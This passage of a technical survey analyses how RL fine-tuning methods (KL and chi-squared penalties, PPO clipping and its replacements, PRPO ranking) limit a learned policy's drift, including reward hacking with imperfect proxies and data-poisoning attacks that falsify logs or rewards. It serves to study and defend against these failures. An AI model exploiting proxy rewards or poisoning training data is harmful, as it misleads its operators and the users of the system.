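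Even then, maximizing the bound can prevent a loss relative to the reference policy. The bound is zero for the reference, so the policy with the highest bound is at least as good. In practice, this means maximizing the measured reward minus $\lambda$ times the square root of the chi-squared divergence, with $\lambda = \tilde\sigma\sqrt{1-\kappa^2}$. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) builds on this framework and notes that a policy should stay closer to the reference when the proxy is weakly correlated with the true reward.

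Laidlaw and colleagues can't directly compute the distance between the situations the two policies visit, so they train a second network to tell the policies' situations and actions apart. They use its output to estimate the log-ratio for each situation and action, then subtract a penalty based on that estimate from the reward before updating the policy with PPO. They tested this in simulations of traffic, a pandemic and glucose control, and in a small grid where a robot waters tomatoes. They also fine-tuned a language model, using a larger reward model in place of the true reward. These are the median true rewards over five runs (higher is better), using the best penalty weight for each method.

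| Method | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Glucose (thousands) | Language model | Grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| No penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
| KL, actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
| Chi-squared, actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 | 6.24 |
| KL, situations and actions | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | – | 6.86 |
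| Chi-squared, situations and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | – | 9.17 |

In glucose control, nearly all of the improvement came from measuring situations, and the choice of divergence made little difference. It mattered more in the grid. For the language model, the advantage of chi-squared over KL divergence was smaller than the spread between runs with the KL penalty.

These results are somewhat optimistic because choosing the best penalty weight required the true reward, which an engineer would not have. The theorem's formula for $\lambda$ does not solve this, since it depends on the correlation with the true reward. However, Laidlaw and colleagues found that penalties on situations, and chi-squared penalties, worked over a wider range of weights, so a poor guess would do less damage.

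The language-model column has no separate results for situations because the two distances coincide there. The reference and learned policies receive the same prompts and write one response to each, so they differ only in their responses. For KL divergence, the two distances also coincide token by token, because only one sequence of tokens leads to any given text. They can differ for a model that uses tools or talks with a user over many turns, because its actions affect what it sees next.

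### Chi-squared preference optimisation

*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) applies chi-squared divergence to training on human preferences. It modifies direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on pairs of responses, one preferred to the other, without a separate reward model. DPO's objective uses the logarithm of the importance ratio, $\ln w$, and implicitly applies a KL penalty toward the reference. The modified method replaces $\ln w$ with $w + \ln w$, which adds a chi-squared penalty.

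This small change greatly lowers the largest possible ratios. If rewards lie between 0 and $R$ and the penalty weight is $\beta$, the best policy under a KL penalty can have ratios as large as $e^{R/\beta}$, but the added term keeps them below about $1 + R/\beta$. Suppose a reward model wrongly gives 1 to a harmful response that the reference policy produces with probability one in a million, and 0 to everything else. The best policy under the KL penalty produces the harmful response 2.2% of the time with $\beta = 0.1$ and 99.8% of the time with $\beta = 0.05$. With the combined penalty, those probabilities are 9 and 18 in a million.

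The combined penalty thus works much like a ratio cap when rewards are bounded. The penalty for raising a response's probability further grows in proportion to the response's ratio, and soon exceeds any possible gain in reward. A chi-squared budget is weaker, since a budget of 100 allowed the same event to become 10,000 times as likely.

Their main theorem compares the learned policy with any other policy $\pi^*$. For a suitable $\beta$, and when the candidate policies come from $M$ possible reward models that include the true one, the learned policy's shortfall is at most a constant times

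$$R\,e^{2R}\sqrt{\frac{\big(1+\chi^2(\pi^* \,\|\, \pi_0)\big)\ln(M/\delta)}{n}}$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$, where $n$ is the number of preference pairs. So the learned policy competes with any policy that the data cover well. The chi-squared divergence is zero when $\pi^*$ is the reference, so with enough data the learned policy can't be much worse than the reference. For DPO, the corresponding bound depends on the candidate policy that the data cover worst.

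The factor $e^{2R}$ in the guarantee is about 22,000 when $R = 5$. Huang and colleagues do not know how to choose the ideal $\beta$ from data. Their theorem also assumes that preferences reflect a single underlying reward, and they prove that no algorithm can have a guarantee of this kind if preferences can be inconsistent, for example with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A.

One of their examples shows how a KL penalty can fail. A common response has probability 1/2 and a true reward of 0.5. Two rare responses have probability $1/(2n)$ each, and one earns 1 while the other earns 0. All other responses earn 0. There is a good chance that neither rare response appears in $n$ preference pairs, so the reward model may swap their rewards. If it does, with $n = 1{,}000$ and $\beta = 0.05$, the best policy under a KL penalty gives the worthless rare response 96% of the time. The policy's average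 true reward is 0.02, compared with 0.25 for the reference. The combined penalty keeps that response at 0.5% and earns 0.50. A KL penalty with $\beta = 0.15$ would have earned 0.47, so much of the combined penalty's benefit here is that it is less sensitive to a bad choice of $\beta$.

Their experiments point the same way. They trained a one-billion-parameter model to summarize posts and had GPT-4o compare its summaries with a baseline. These are the percentages of comparisons it won, averaged over three runs:

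| Penalty weight | Passes over the data | Chi-squared method | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5 | 55.8 |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0 | 38.0 |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6 | 14.7 |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6 | 0.5 |

At the usual setting for DPO, in the first row, the difference is not significant. The chi-squared method did much better than DPO when training went on too long or the penalty was too weak. This is partly because the same $\beta$ is a stronger penalty under the chi-squared method, which also kept the model closer to the reference in KL divergence.

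### The reference's own rate of harm

These calculations all assume that $p$ is known. If the event has a probability of 0.1% under the reference policy, the learned policy can raise it to 0.2% under a ratio cap of 2, to 32% under a chi-squared divergence of 100, and to 100% under a KL divergence of 10 nats. The total variation bound is the only one that hardly changes with $p$.

If a harmful event has not happened in $n$ independent trials, its probability is below about $3/n$ with 95% confidence. Showing that harm is as rare as one in a million therefore takes about three million trials without harm. After 10,000 harmless visits, a website's operator can conclude only that the rate of harm is below about 0.03%. If the reference policy's rate were 0.03%, a ratio cap of 2 would allow the learned policy a rate of 0.06%, and a chi-squared limit of 100 would allow 17%.

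The correlation in Laidlaw and colleagues' theorem depends on the same knowledge. Suppose the measured reward matches the true reward except that it omits a one-in-a-million loss of 100 standard deviations. The correlation between the two rewards is then 0.995. An engineer who estimates it from 10,000 of the reference policy's actions will almost certainly see no such loss, find a correlation of 1, and conclude that no penalty is needed.

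The number of recorded losses, $n$, limits how low a loss rate conformal policy control can certify. The method adds an imaginary worst-case record with a weight of at least $1/(n+1)$, so with 1,000 records and losses between 0 and 1, no policy can pass at a tolerance below about one in a thousand. The records must also come from the reference policy, so if that policy imitates people, records of those people's behavior are not enough.

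## Whether clipping keeps a policy within its range

The worst cases in the last section apply only to a policy that stays within its limit, and a clipped objective does not ensure that. Liu points out that any ratio of $1+\epsilon$ or more maximizes PPO's objective for an action with a positive advantage, as does any ratio from zero to $1-\epsilon$ for an action with a negative advantage. A policy far outside the range therefore scores as well as one at its edge.

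### How other actions push a ratio out

The news site's ten-visit log is enough to show the problem. The common headline got five clicks from nine views, and the rare one got one click from its only view. If each visit's advantage is its reward minus the average of 0.6, a click counts +0.4 and a visit without one counts −0.6. The advantages then sum to −0.4 for the common headline and +0.4 for the rare one.

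With the usual range of 0.8 to 1.2, the lucky click stops increasing the objective once the rare headline's probability passes 0.12. But the visits to the common headline keep increasing the objective as that headline's probability falls from 0.9 to 0.72, where its ratio reaches 0.8. The remaining probability must go to the rare headline, so the policy that maximizes the clipped objective shows it with probability 0.28, a ratio of 2.8 against a limit of 1.2. Liu derives the general form of this effect, which he calls leaky clipping, and shows that it can occur even with a KL penalty.

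The policy stops at 0.28 only because some visitors clicked on the common headline, so showing that headline even less often would lower the score. Suppose the algorithm instead gave all nine visits the same slightly negative advantage, as it might if it used a learned estimate of value. Showing the rare headline every time would then score exactly as well as showing it 28% of the time.

In a neural network, this also happens between unrelated situations, because the same parameters set all the probabilities. Wang, He and colleagues (2019), in *Truly Proximal Policy Optimization*, give the condition. Let $\hat L$ be the clipped objective for the whole batch, and let sample $t$ have a ratio $w_t$ that is already outside the range on the side its advantage favors. That sample contributes no gradient of its own. If

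$$\langle \nabla \hat L,\; \nabla w_t \rangle\, A_t > 0$$

then a small enough gradient step moves $w_t$ further out. In words, the other samples are pushing the parameters in a direction that happens to move this ratio outward too. Momentum can have the same effect, since many optimisers keep moving partly in the direction of earlier steps.

Wang and colleagues checked the condition on a million samples from standard control tasks. It held for 25% to 45% of them, depending on the task. On almost all the tasks, some ratios went above 4, although the upper limit was 1.2.

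They also prove that keeping the sampled action's ratio in range would not by itself limit the KL divergence. Suppose the old policy gives three actions probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the batch contains only the first. A new policy with probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 has a ratio of 1 on that action, but its KL divergence, with the old policy first, is infinite. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Policy Optimization*, reply that this is an extreme case with a single data point, and that across a large batch the average size of $w-1$ does track the total variation distance. Their objection is fair when the batch covers the likely actions, but it still requires the ratios to stay in range.

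### Rollback

Wang and colleagues' remedy is to make the objective fall once a ratio leaves the range, instead of staying flat. For a good action with a ratio above $1+\epsilon$, they replace the constant $1+\epsilon$ with

$$-\alpha w + (1+\alpha)(1+\epsilon)$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the pull. With $\alpha = 0.3$ and an advantage of 1, a ratio of 1.5 now scores 1.11, less than the 1.2 at the edge. They call this a rollback. A mirror-image rule applies to bad actions whose ratios fall too low.

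The pull has to outweigh whatever pushes the policy out of its range. On the news site, the common headline's visits push the rare headline up about a ninth as hard as the lucky click did before it reached the limit. A rollback with $\alpha = 0.1$ is therefore slightly too weak, and the best policy still shows the rare headline with probability 0.28. With $\alpha = 0.2$, that probability stops at 0.12. Wang and colleagues prove that the best policy is guaranteed to stay within the range only as $\alpha$ goes to infinity. *Proximal Policy Optimization Smoothed Algorithm* (2020) objects that $\alpha$ has to be tuned for each problem, with values from 0.02 to 0.3 in use, and that the method can fail to converge when ratios become extremely large.

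The full method, Truly PPO, measures KL divergence instead of the ratio. It subtracts a KL penalty when a state's divergence exceeds a threshold and the sample's objective has improved. In theory this guarantees that performance never falls, but the guarantee requires a penalty weight equal to the factor in the 2015 bound, which allows only tiny steps. In practice, the method learned faster than PPO and scored higher on the benchmark tasks.

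### A ranking that leaves PRPO's range

PRPO, whose reference is supposed to be the safe policy, has the same weakness. Gupta and colleagues write that PRPO removes the incentive to rank documents very differently from the safe ranker, and so limits how far performance can fall. A three-document example shows that removing this incentive does not guarantee such a limit.

Suppose the logging policy always ranks documents A, B and C in that order. Discounted cumulative gain gives the three positions weights of 1, 0.631 and 0.5. Let the estimated values $r(d)$ be 0.01 for A and 1 for each of B and C, and let the clipping limits be 0.667 and 1.5. These are the scores of all six possible rankings:

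| Ranking | PRPO objective | A's weight relative to the log |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 2.010 | 1 |
| A, C, B | 2.054 + 0.010 = 2.064 | 1 |
| B, A, C | 2.506 | 0.631 |
| B, C, A | 2.767 | 0.5 |
| C, A, B | 2.299 | 0.631 |
| C, B, A | 2.505 | 0.5 |

The ranking B, C, A has the highest clipped objective. Document B's ratio is 1/0.631 = 1.585, which is clipped to 1.5. C's ratio is 0.631/0.5 = 1.262, which is not clipped. A keeps only half its weight, so its ratio of 0.5 is well below the lower limit of 0.667, but this lowers the objective by only 0.005.

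The lower limit never applied to A, because PRPO uses it only for documents with a negative $r(d)$. A's value is positive, so the objective favors moving it back up, but only in proportion to that value, which is a hundredth of the others'. If the estimates are wrong and A was the only relevant document, the new ranking is half as useful as the old one. A ranker required to satisfy the limits would have to keep A first, because even second place would give it a ratio of 0.631, below the lower limit. It could choose only between A, B, C and A, C, B, and neither ranking would lose any usefulness in that case.

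The values for B and C correspond to estimated relevances of 1.58 and 2. Relevance is a probability, so it can't exceed 1, but the doubly robust estimate of it can when clicks are few. The example doesn't depend on this, because the best ranking is still B, C, A with values of 0.5, which correspond to relevances of 0.79 and 1.

Narrower limits do not reliably help. The proof of PRPO's safety theorem sets both limits to 1, and at that setting the original ranking wins in this example, by 2.010 to 2.005. But at limits of 0.99 and 1.01, B, C, A scores 2.025 and wins again, so a tolerance of 1% on each document permits the loss of half the usefulness. This happens because a ranker that returns a single order cannot move a document by just 1%. A ranker that randomises can, and its best policy at these limits leaves A with about 99% of its original weight. At the wider limits of 0.667 and 1.5,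 even a randomising ranker does best by always putting A last.

### Two tokens and a different measure of distance

In 2026, Qi and colleagues also objected that the ratio is the wrong thing to clip in language models. They base this on the two changes described at the start, where one token's probability rises from 0.0001 to 0.01 and another's falls from 0.99 to 0.80. With a range of 0.8 to 1.2, clipping blocks the rise and permits the fall, although the fall moves far more probability.

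Total variation distance depends on the average of $|w-1|$ over all the old policy's actions, but PPO checks $|w-1|$ only for the token the model generated. This single-sample estimate of the average is very noisy when the vocabulary has many rare tokens. Small numerical differences between the software that generates text and the software that trains the model are enough to greatly change a rare token's ratio, while hardly affecting the total variation distance.

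Their method, divergence proximal policy optimisation (DPPO), decides whether to use each token's gradient by estimating how far the whole distribution has moved. It discards the gradient if two things are true: the update would push the token's probability further from its old value, and the estimated distance is already above a threshold $\delta$. Computing the distance over the entire vocabulary would take too much memory. The simplest version therefore compares only two outcomes, the generated token and everything else, which gives

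$$D = |\pi(y_t \mid s_t) - \pi_0(y_t \mid s_t)|$$

where $y_t$ is the generated token, $s_t$ the text before it and $\pi_0$ the policy that generated the batch. This can miss a change. If the generated token stays at 0.5 while the other half of the probability moves to entirely different tokens, $D$ is zero and the true distance is 0.5. A version that also tracks the 20 most likely tokens would usually catch this, but in training it performed about the same.

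Qi and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with 8 and 30 billion parameters in five configurations on about 13,000 mathematics problems, then tested them on AIME competition questions. DPPO learned faster than GRPO with a raised upper clipping limit, reached higher scores and stayed stable in all five configurations. The rival methods often became unstable, and some runs collapsed. Even without router replay, a technique for stabilising models built from many specialised sub-networks, DPPO did better than rivals that used it.

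DPPO blocks the large changes that clipping lets through only if its threshold is low enough. A ratio within the usual clipping range of 0.8 to 1.2 never changes a token's probability by more than 0.2. With a threshold of 0.2, DPPO would therefore permit everything that clipping permits, including the fall from 0.99 to 0.80. Any advantage over clipping at that threshold would have to come from the changes to rarer tokens that clipping blocks and DPPO allows.

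Another of their experiments suggests that those changes matter. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model with GRPO but removed the clipping for tokens with a probability below 0.1, and the model learned substantially faster. Removing only the upper limit, which would let a token's probability rise from 0.0001 to 0.01, brought no significant gain. Removing only the lower limit sped up learning at first, but performance later dropped as the model's outputs lost their variety. Removing both limits worked best.

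"Harmless" here means that the change doesn't destabilize training. If the rare token is the start of a dangerous answer, raising its probability from 0.0001 to 0.01 makes that answer a hundred times as common. A threshold of 0.2 would let a one-in-a-million token reach 20% probability in a single round. DPPO is better at keeping training from collapsing, but it lacks the protection against rare events that a limit on the ratio is meant to provide.

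### What the other replacements enforce

DPPO still only discards gradients, so it does nothing to bring a token back once other updates have pushed it past the threshold. Several other methods add a correction for this or change where the limit is set.

Xie and colleagues' simple policy optimisation replaces clipping with a quadratic penalty:

$$wA - \frac{|A|}{2\epsilon}(w-1)^2$$

One alternative to PPO uses an objective that, for a single sample, is highest when the probability ratio $w$ between the new and old policies is exactly $1+\epsilon$ or $1-\epsilon$, depending on the sign of the advantage. The pull back grows with the distance beyond that point. The two methods were compared on six simulated robot tasks, using the largest batch average of $|w-1|$ at any time in training. With seven-layer networks, PPO's largest average ranged from 113 to 4,019 across the tasks, while the alternative's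 stayed below 0.2. The alternative also earned higher returns on all six tasks. With three-layer networks, PPO's largest average was between 0.16 and 0.23 on four tasks and above 2,500 on the other two, and PPO earned higher returns on three of the six.

The true average of $|w-1|$ is twice the total variation distance, so it can't exceed 2. The averages in the thousands were taken over the actions the policy was trained on, and they are probably so large because PPO had concentrated its probability on those actions. Swaminathan and Joachims described this problem for logged data and called it propensity overfitting.

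For language models, a quadratic penalty on the ratio is very sensitive to rare tokens. *Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL* (Yao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) therefore multiplies the penalty by the token's old probability. For a single sample, the best change in probability is then $\delta$, up or down. This is the same limit as in DPPO, but the penalty also pulls the probability back if it moves past the limit. Like Xie and colleagues, the paper also scales the penalty by the size of the advantage, so that doubling every reward does not move the limit. The method made training more stable and efficient across several model sizes and architectures.

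*BandPO* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) keeps clipping but calculates a separate range for each token. The range runs from the lowest to the highest probability that any policy within a fixed KL budget could give that token. Ordinary clipping lets a token with probability 0.08 rise to 0.096, and one with probability 0.8 rise to 0.96. With a KL(old‖new) budget of 0.1 nats, BandPO's upper limits are about 0.25 and 0.94. On mathematics benchmarks, three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters did better with these ranges than with fixed ones, and their outputs stayed more varied.

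Ao and colleagues start from the ideal update described earlier, which multiplies each probability by $1+\epsilon$ or $1-\epsilon$. Their practical algorithm, bounded policy optimization, penalizes each ratio's distance from that target in proportion to the advantage. This is Wang and colleagues' rollback with $\alpha = 1$, except that it uses the median action value instead of the mean to decide which way each action's probability should move. The algorithm generally matched or beat PPO on simulated robots and video games, and a version for language models generally matched or beat GRPO.

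The table applies each rule to Qi and colleagues' two tokens, with a positive advantage for the token whose probability rose and a negative advantage for the one whose probability fell. Each number multiplies the token's gradient, so 1 leaves the gradient unchanged, 0 removes it, and a negative number reverses it. The limits are 0.2 on the ratio or the change in probability, and 0.1 nats for BandPO.

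| Method | Quantity limited | Rise from 0.0001 to 0.01 | Fall from 0.99 to 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Ratio | 0 | 1 |
| Rollback, $\alpha = 0.3$ | Ratio | −0.3 | 1 |
| Bounded policy optimisation | Ratio | −1 | 1 |
| Simple policy optimisation | Ratio | −494 | 0.04 |
| DPPO | Change in probability | 1 | 1 |
| Yao and colleagues' penalty | Change in probability | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| BandPO | Range from a KL budget | 1 | 0 |

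At these settings, only BandPO permits the rise and blocks the fall, as Qi and colleagues wanted. An operator worried about rare harmful outputs would want the opposite result in the third column and would prefer the methods that limit the ratio.

*QUATRO* (Lee, Lyou and colleagues, 2026) limits the KL divergence of the whole response, separately for each prompt. It solves for the best policy within that limit and trains toward it. The resulting objective reduces each response's advantage by the logarithm of its probability ratio, so as a response becomes much more likely, training raises its probability less and eventually lowers it. This addresses the way small changes compound along a response, which limits on single tokens do not.

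None of these methods strictly enforces the limit. Each acts only on the actions in the batch, and the gradients from the other actions can counteract its effect on any one of them. Ao and colleagues' guarantee weakens as the network's distance from the ideal policy grows. To make the limit hold for every action, the operator has to enforce it on the finished policy, as conformal policy control does by truncating the optimised policy's probabilities and rescaling them.

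### The case for clipping

PPO has trained many useful policies, and the worst cases above are arguably uncommon when engineers use it with care. Wang and colleagues disagree with researchers who attribute PPO's success mainly to implementation details other than clipping. They found that clipping restrains the policy and helps keep training stable, even though it does not keep the ratios in range.

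Liu lists several reasons why ratios usually stay moderate. Ratios start at 1 and change in small steps, so they tend to stop near the edge of the flat region instead of moving far into it. Samples with positive and negative advantages share a network, which tends to limit large changes, although this sharing can also push a ratio out of range. Many implementations also add a KL penalty.

Noise in the advantages can also keep a policy within its range. If the same action sometimes has a positive advantage and sometimes a negative one, its negative samples keep their full slope when the ratio rises above the range, and pull it back down. The clicks on the common headline likewise pulled its ratio up from below the range. Liu proves that when an action has advantages of both signs, its best ratio lies inside the range, as long as the requirement that probabilities add up to 1 does not interfere.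 This protection depends on having several observations of the same action in the same situation. The rare headline had only one. Most of a language model's tokens also have only one, because the model seldom generates the same long text twice.

Ao and colleagues explain why clipping works when it does. PPO's objective pushes each ratio toward nearly the same target as their ideal update does, but stops pushing once the ratio reaches the limit. If training ends soon after the ratios get there, the resulting policy is close to one that provably improves on the previous policy.

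All this depends on a small learning rate and few passes over each batch. With a single update per batch, every ratio is 1 when the algorithm computes the gradient, apart from software differences, so clipping has no effect and only the step size keeps the policy close. Lee and colleagues tested a relative of GRPO that clips a ratio averaged over the whole response. When they raised either the learning rate from $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-5}$ or the number of updates per batch from one to two and then five, performance became unstable and declined, and the share of samples outside the range rose sharply. A low learning rate is not always enough, since Qi and colleagues' runs without a trust region collapsed even at about $10^{-6}$.

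The defence is weaker when the reference policy is fixed. PPO soon replaces its batch with new data from the latest policy, so an action that has become too common is likely to appear in the next batch, where a low reward can correct it. A ranker trained on one log gets no such correction before deployment, and it usually makes many passes over the same clicks. Gupta and colleagues stop training early, but they use other clicks from the same users to decide when to stop. It would be safer to compare each document's weight under the new ranker with its weight under the production ranker before deployment, and to reject or repair any ranking outside the limits. In the three-document example, that check would catch the demotion of A.

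## What adversarial and biased logs do to the guarantees

Engineers can compare each document's weight under a new ranker with its weight under the production ranker without using clicks, so false clicks can't affect that check. Most other guarantees depend on the log, which can be wrong about the rewards, the probabilities with which the old system acted, or the situations that users will bring. If engineers estimate the reference policy from the log, that estimate can be wrong too. These errors can occur without an attacker, but an attacker can place them where they do the most damage.

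| What is wrong | Ratio cap on the deployed policy | Confidence bounds and fading penalties | Conformal policy control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards | Holds | Fail | Holds if the recorded losses are true |
| Recorded probabilities | Holds only if the cap uses the real ones | Fail | Fails |
| Reference estimated from the log | Fails | Fail | Fails |
| Mix of situations | Holds relative to the reference | Fail | Fails until someone recalibrates it |

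### The adversarial-click experiment

Gupta and colleagues tested their ranking methods on simulated users who do the opposite of what the trust-bias click model assumes. Where an honest user would click with probability $\alpha_k R(d) + \tau_k$, an adversarial user clicks with probability

$$1 - \big(\alpha_k R(d) + \tau_k\big)$$

Adversarial users never click on a perfectly relevant document ranked first, but they click on an irrelevant one there 35% of the time. They click on 40% of perfectly relevant documents ranked fifth and 92% of irrelevant ones.

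The relevance estimate still corrects the clicks as if the users were honest. If a document always appears at position $k$, its estimated relevance converges to

$$\frac{1 - \alpha_k R(d) - 2\tau_k}{\alpha_k} = \frac{1-2\tau_k}{\alpha_k} - R(d)$$

True relevance now enters the estimate with the wrong sign. A perfectly relevant document in first place gets an estimate of −1.86, while an irrelevant one in fifth place gets 1.62. More data only brings the estimates closer to these wrong values.

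For this test, PRPO's clipping limits stayed constant as the log grew. The lower limit was $b$ and the upper limit was $1/b$, with $b$ set to 1, 0.65, 0.5 or 0.25. With $b = 1$, which gives no reward for any change, the learned ranker never fell below the production ranker after about 400 queries. With the smaller values of $b$, which allow wider ranges, it did fall below the production ranker, but the losses levelled off. The largest drops, averaged over ten runs, were about 12% on Yahoo!, 10% on MSLR and 20% on Istella.

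The paper and Gupta's thesis both attribute these drops to "greater values" of the setting. By their own definition, however, smaller values of $b$ give wider ranges, so the drops occur at the smaller values.

Safe doubly robust ranking, which uses a penalty on exposure instead of clipping, did much worse. Its performance fell drastically as the log grew, even at $\delta = 0.01$, the strictest setting. If a ranker swaps the two documents above, so that the irrelevant one comes first, its estimated performance rises by 1.39 clicks per query, although its true performance falls by 0.4. That false gain doesn't shrink as the log grows, but at $\delta = 0.01$ the penalty for making such a swap on every query falls from 0.43 clicks after 100 queries to 0.004 after a million.

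PRPO's losses levelled off because clipping limits what each document can add to the objective, however many false clicks it receives. With $b = 0.25$, a document that had 1% of the top position's weight under the production ranker can add at most 4% of its estimated relevance. Filling the page with documents that the production ranker rarely showed therefore raises the objective only a little.

Clipping did less to protect the order of results within the page, because the weights of the five positions in this experiment run only from 1 to 0.6. If the production ranker always shows the same five documents in the same order, reordering them can't move any ratio outside the range 0.6 to 1.67, so PRPO would place no limit on their order at $b = 0.5$ or 0.25.

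Gupta and colleagues call their simulated users maximally adversarial, but these users follow a fixed rule and do not respond to PRPO's limits. An attacker who chose clicks document by document could aim for estimates like those in the three-document example, where the best ranking under PRPO lost half its usefulness at a range of 0.667 to 1.5. The experiment is good evidence that constant clipping limits the damage from inverted clicks, but it does not show how much damage the worst possible attack could do.

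### Loosening schedules under attack

The version of PRPO that withstood adversarial clicks used different clipping limits from the version that performed so well with honest clicks. In the main experiment, the lower limit was $100/N$ after $N$ queries. The allowed range widens to 0.25 to 4 at 400 queries and to 0.0001 to 10,000 at a million. Gupta and colleagues also tried a slower schedule, with a lower limit of $1/\log N$. If the logarithm is natural, that limit falls below 0.25 after about 55 queries and reaches 0.05 after a billion.

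As the range widens, PRPO's objective turns into the unprotected doubly robust objective. With false clicks, that objective favors the same bad rankings that safe doubly robust ranking learned. Gupta and colleagues tested the loosening schedules only on honest clicks, so no experiment shows how quickly performance would collapse, but given how the objective is defined, the protection almost certainly disappears.

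PRPO's two main results apply to different settings. It can match unprotected learning when honest data are plentiful, or it can limit the damage from false clicks, but no single schedule for its limits has been shown to do both. The number of queries indicates how much random error remains, but not whether the clicks are honest. To loosen the limits safely, an operator needs evidence that can't be influenced by false clicks, such as relevance grades from trusted people.

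### Click models that are wrong without an attacker

Ordinary users can mislead a ranker if they don't click the way its click model assumes. Suppose users have the trust bias in Gupta and colleagues' simulation, but the ranker corrects only for how often users look at each position, which it assumes is 100% of the time for the first and 60% for the fifth. An irrelevant document in first place gets clicks from 65% of users, so its estimated relevance is 0.65. A document in fifth place with a relevance of 0.5 gets clicks from 34%, so its estimate is 0.34/0.6 = 0.57. The result is no worse than the production ranking, but the irrelevant document stays on top however much data is collected.

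The opposite mistake, correcting for trust bias that users don't have, can make the ranking worse. Suppose a document in first place has a relevance of 0.6 and gets clicks from 60% of users. Its estimated relevance is (0.60 − 0.65)/0.35 = −0.14. A document in fifth place with a relevance of 0.3 gets clicks from 18%, and its estimated relevance is (0.18 − 0.08)/0.52 = 0.19. These estimates favor putting the less relevant document first.

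Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that their confidence bound requires both the right click model and the right parameters. If either is wrong, a larger log tightens the bound around a wrong estimate. A limit that the deployed ranker must satisfy still bounds the loss, because that limit doesn't use the click model or its parameters.

### When only part of the log is false

Inverted clicks corrupt the whole log. Most attackers can reach only a small part of it, but that may be enough to distort a policy's estimated value. *Data Poisoning Attacks on Off-Policy Policy Evaluation Methods* (Lobo, Singh and colleagues, 2024) measured how far small changes to a log can move that estimate. The attacker knows the data, the policy and the estimation method, and may alter a limited share of the entries by a limited amount each. Changing 3% to 5% of the recorded states produced errors of more than 340%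 in a simulation of HIV treatment and more than 100% in Mountain Car, a standard control task.

Weighted importance sampling, which divides by the sum of the weights, was among the more robust methods, but a weighted doubly robust estimate was among the least robust. Part of the weakness comes from estimating the logging policy from the log, because false entries then distort the weights as well as the values. High-confidence tests do not protect against false entries, because their failure probability covers only the random error in an uncorrupted log.

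A few false log entries can cause a large error if they all concern an action that was rarely taken. On the news site, the rare headline appears on 10% of visits and has a true click rate of 20%. Suppose an attacker can falsify 3% of the log and uses all of it to change non-clicks on the rare headline to clicks. The headline's apparent click rate rises by 0.03/0.10 = 0.3, to 50%, the same as the common headline's. An honest log would look the same if the rare headline's true click rate were 50%. No method can distinguish these two cases from the log, so any estimate must be wrong by at least 0.15 in one of them.

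If an attacker falsifies a share $\varepsilon$ of the log, and an action makes up a share $\xi$ of the log, the attacker can shift that action's average logged reward by up to $\varepsilon/\xi$, for rewards between 0 and 1. Once $\varepsilon$ reaches $\xi$, the attacker can replace everything the log contains about the action. *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) proves a version of this for tasks with many steps. In that version, $\xi$ measures how well the log covers the least-covered combination of features, and the learning guarantee is vacuous unless $\varepsilon \le \xi$.

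With $H$ steps, $d$ features and the best possible coverage, the learned policy falls short of the best policy by an amount of order

$$H^3 d\,\varepsilon$$

even with unlimited data. The paper also proves that no method can improve on this except in its dependence on $H$. Leaving out constants, ten steps, ten features and a false share of 0.1% give a shortfall of 10. If each step earns at most 1, that is as much as any policy could earn.

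Later bounds have the same structure. *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* (2023) measures the total size of the corruption, $\zeta$, instead of the share of false entries, and proves a loss of order $\zeta/n$ for $n$ records. Its theory requires knowing $\zeta$, which operators seldom do, and its experiments treat the corresponding setting as a tuning parameter. For methods that learn a model of the environment, *Towards Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Against Adversarial Corruption* (2024) also divides the corruption by the log's coverage, and proves a lower bound that matches its guarantee up to a factor of $H$.

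*Sparse Offline Reinforcement Learning with Corruption Robustness* (Tran, Nika and colleagues, 2026) extends these results to logs with more features than records, provided only $s$ of the features matter. It also weakens the coverage requirement, so that the log need only cover the best policy's behavior. The resulting bound is of order $H^3\sqrt{s\kappa\varepsilon}$, where $\kappa$ is larger when the log covers the best policy poorly. Because of the square root, even a small amount of corruption can make the bound much larger. When $\varepsilon$ is 1%, $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ is 10%, and halving the bound requires cutting the corruption to a quarter.

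These guarantees limit how far the learned policy falls short of the best policy, and they become useless when too much of the log is false. A ratio cap instead limits the loss relative to the reference policy, even if every reward in the log is false. An operator can use both by training with a robust method and then capping the result.

### Corrupted rewards and preferences

When true rewards can occasionally be very large, false ones are even harder to detect. Maity and Mitra (2026), in *Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous Q-learning with Near-Optimal Rates*, study an agent that receives an arbitrary false reward with probability $\varepsilon$ at each step. Their algorithm averages the rewards for each state and action after trimming extreme values, and rejects averages outside a range that narrows as data accumulate. After $T$ steps, the error in its estimated values is of order

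$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{T}} + \sqrt{\varepsilon}$$

More data removes the first term but not the second, and Maity and Mitra prove that no algorithm can avoid an error of order $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$.

An example shows where the square root comes from. In one case, an action always earns 0, but the attacker reports a reward of $1/\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ with probability $\varepsilon$. In a second case, the action actually earns $1/\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ with that probability, and the attacker imitates honest rewards. The agent sees the same distribution of rewards in both cases, but the true averages are 0 and $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, so any estimate is off by at least $\sqrt{\varepsilon}/2$ in one of them. With 1% corruption, the large reward is 10 and the unavoidable error is 0.05, although the honest rewards in the second case have a standard deviation of only about 1.

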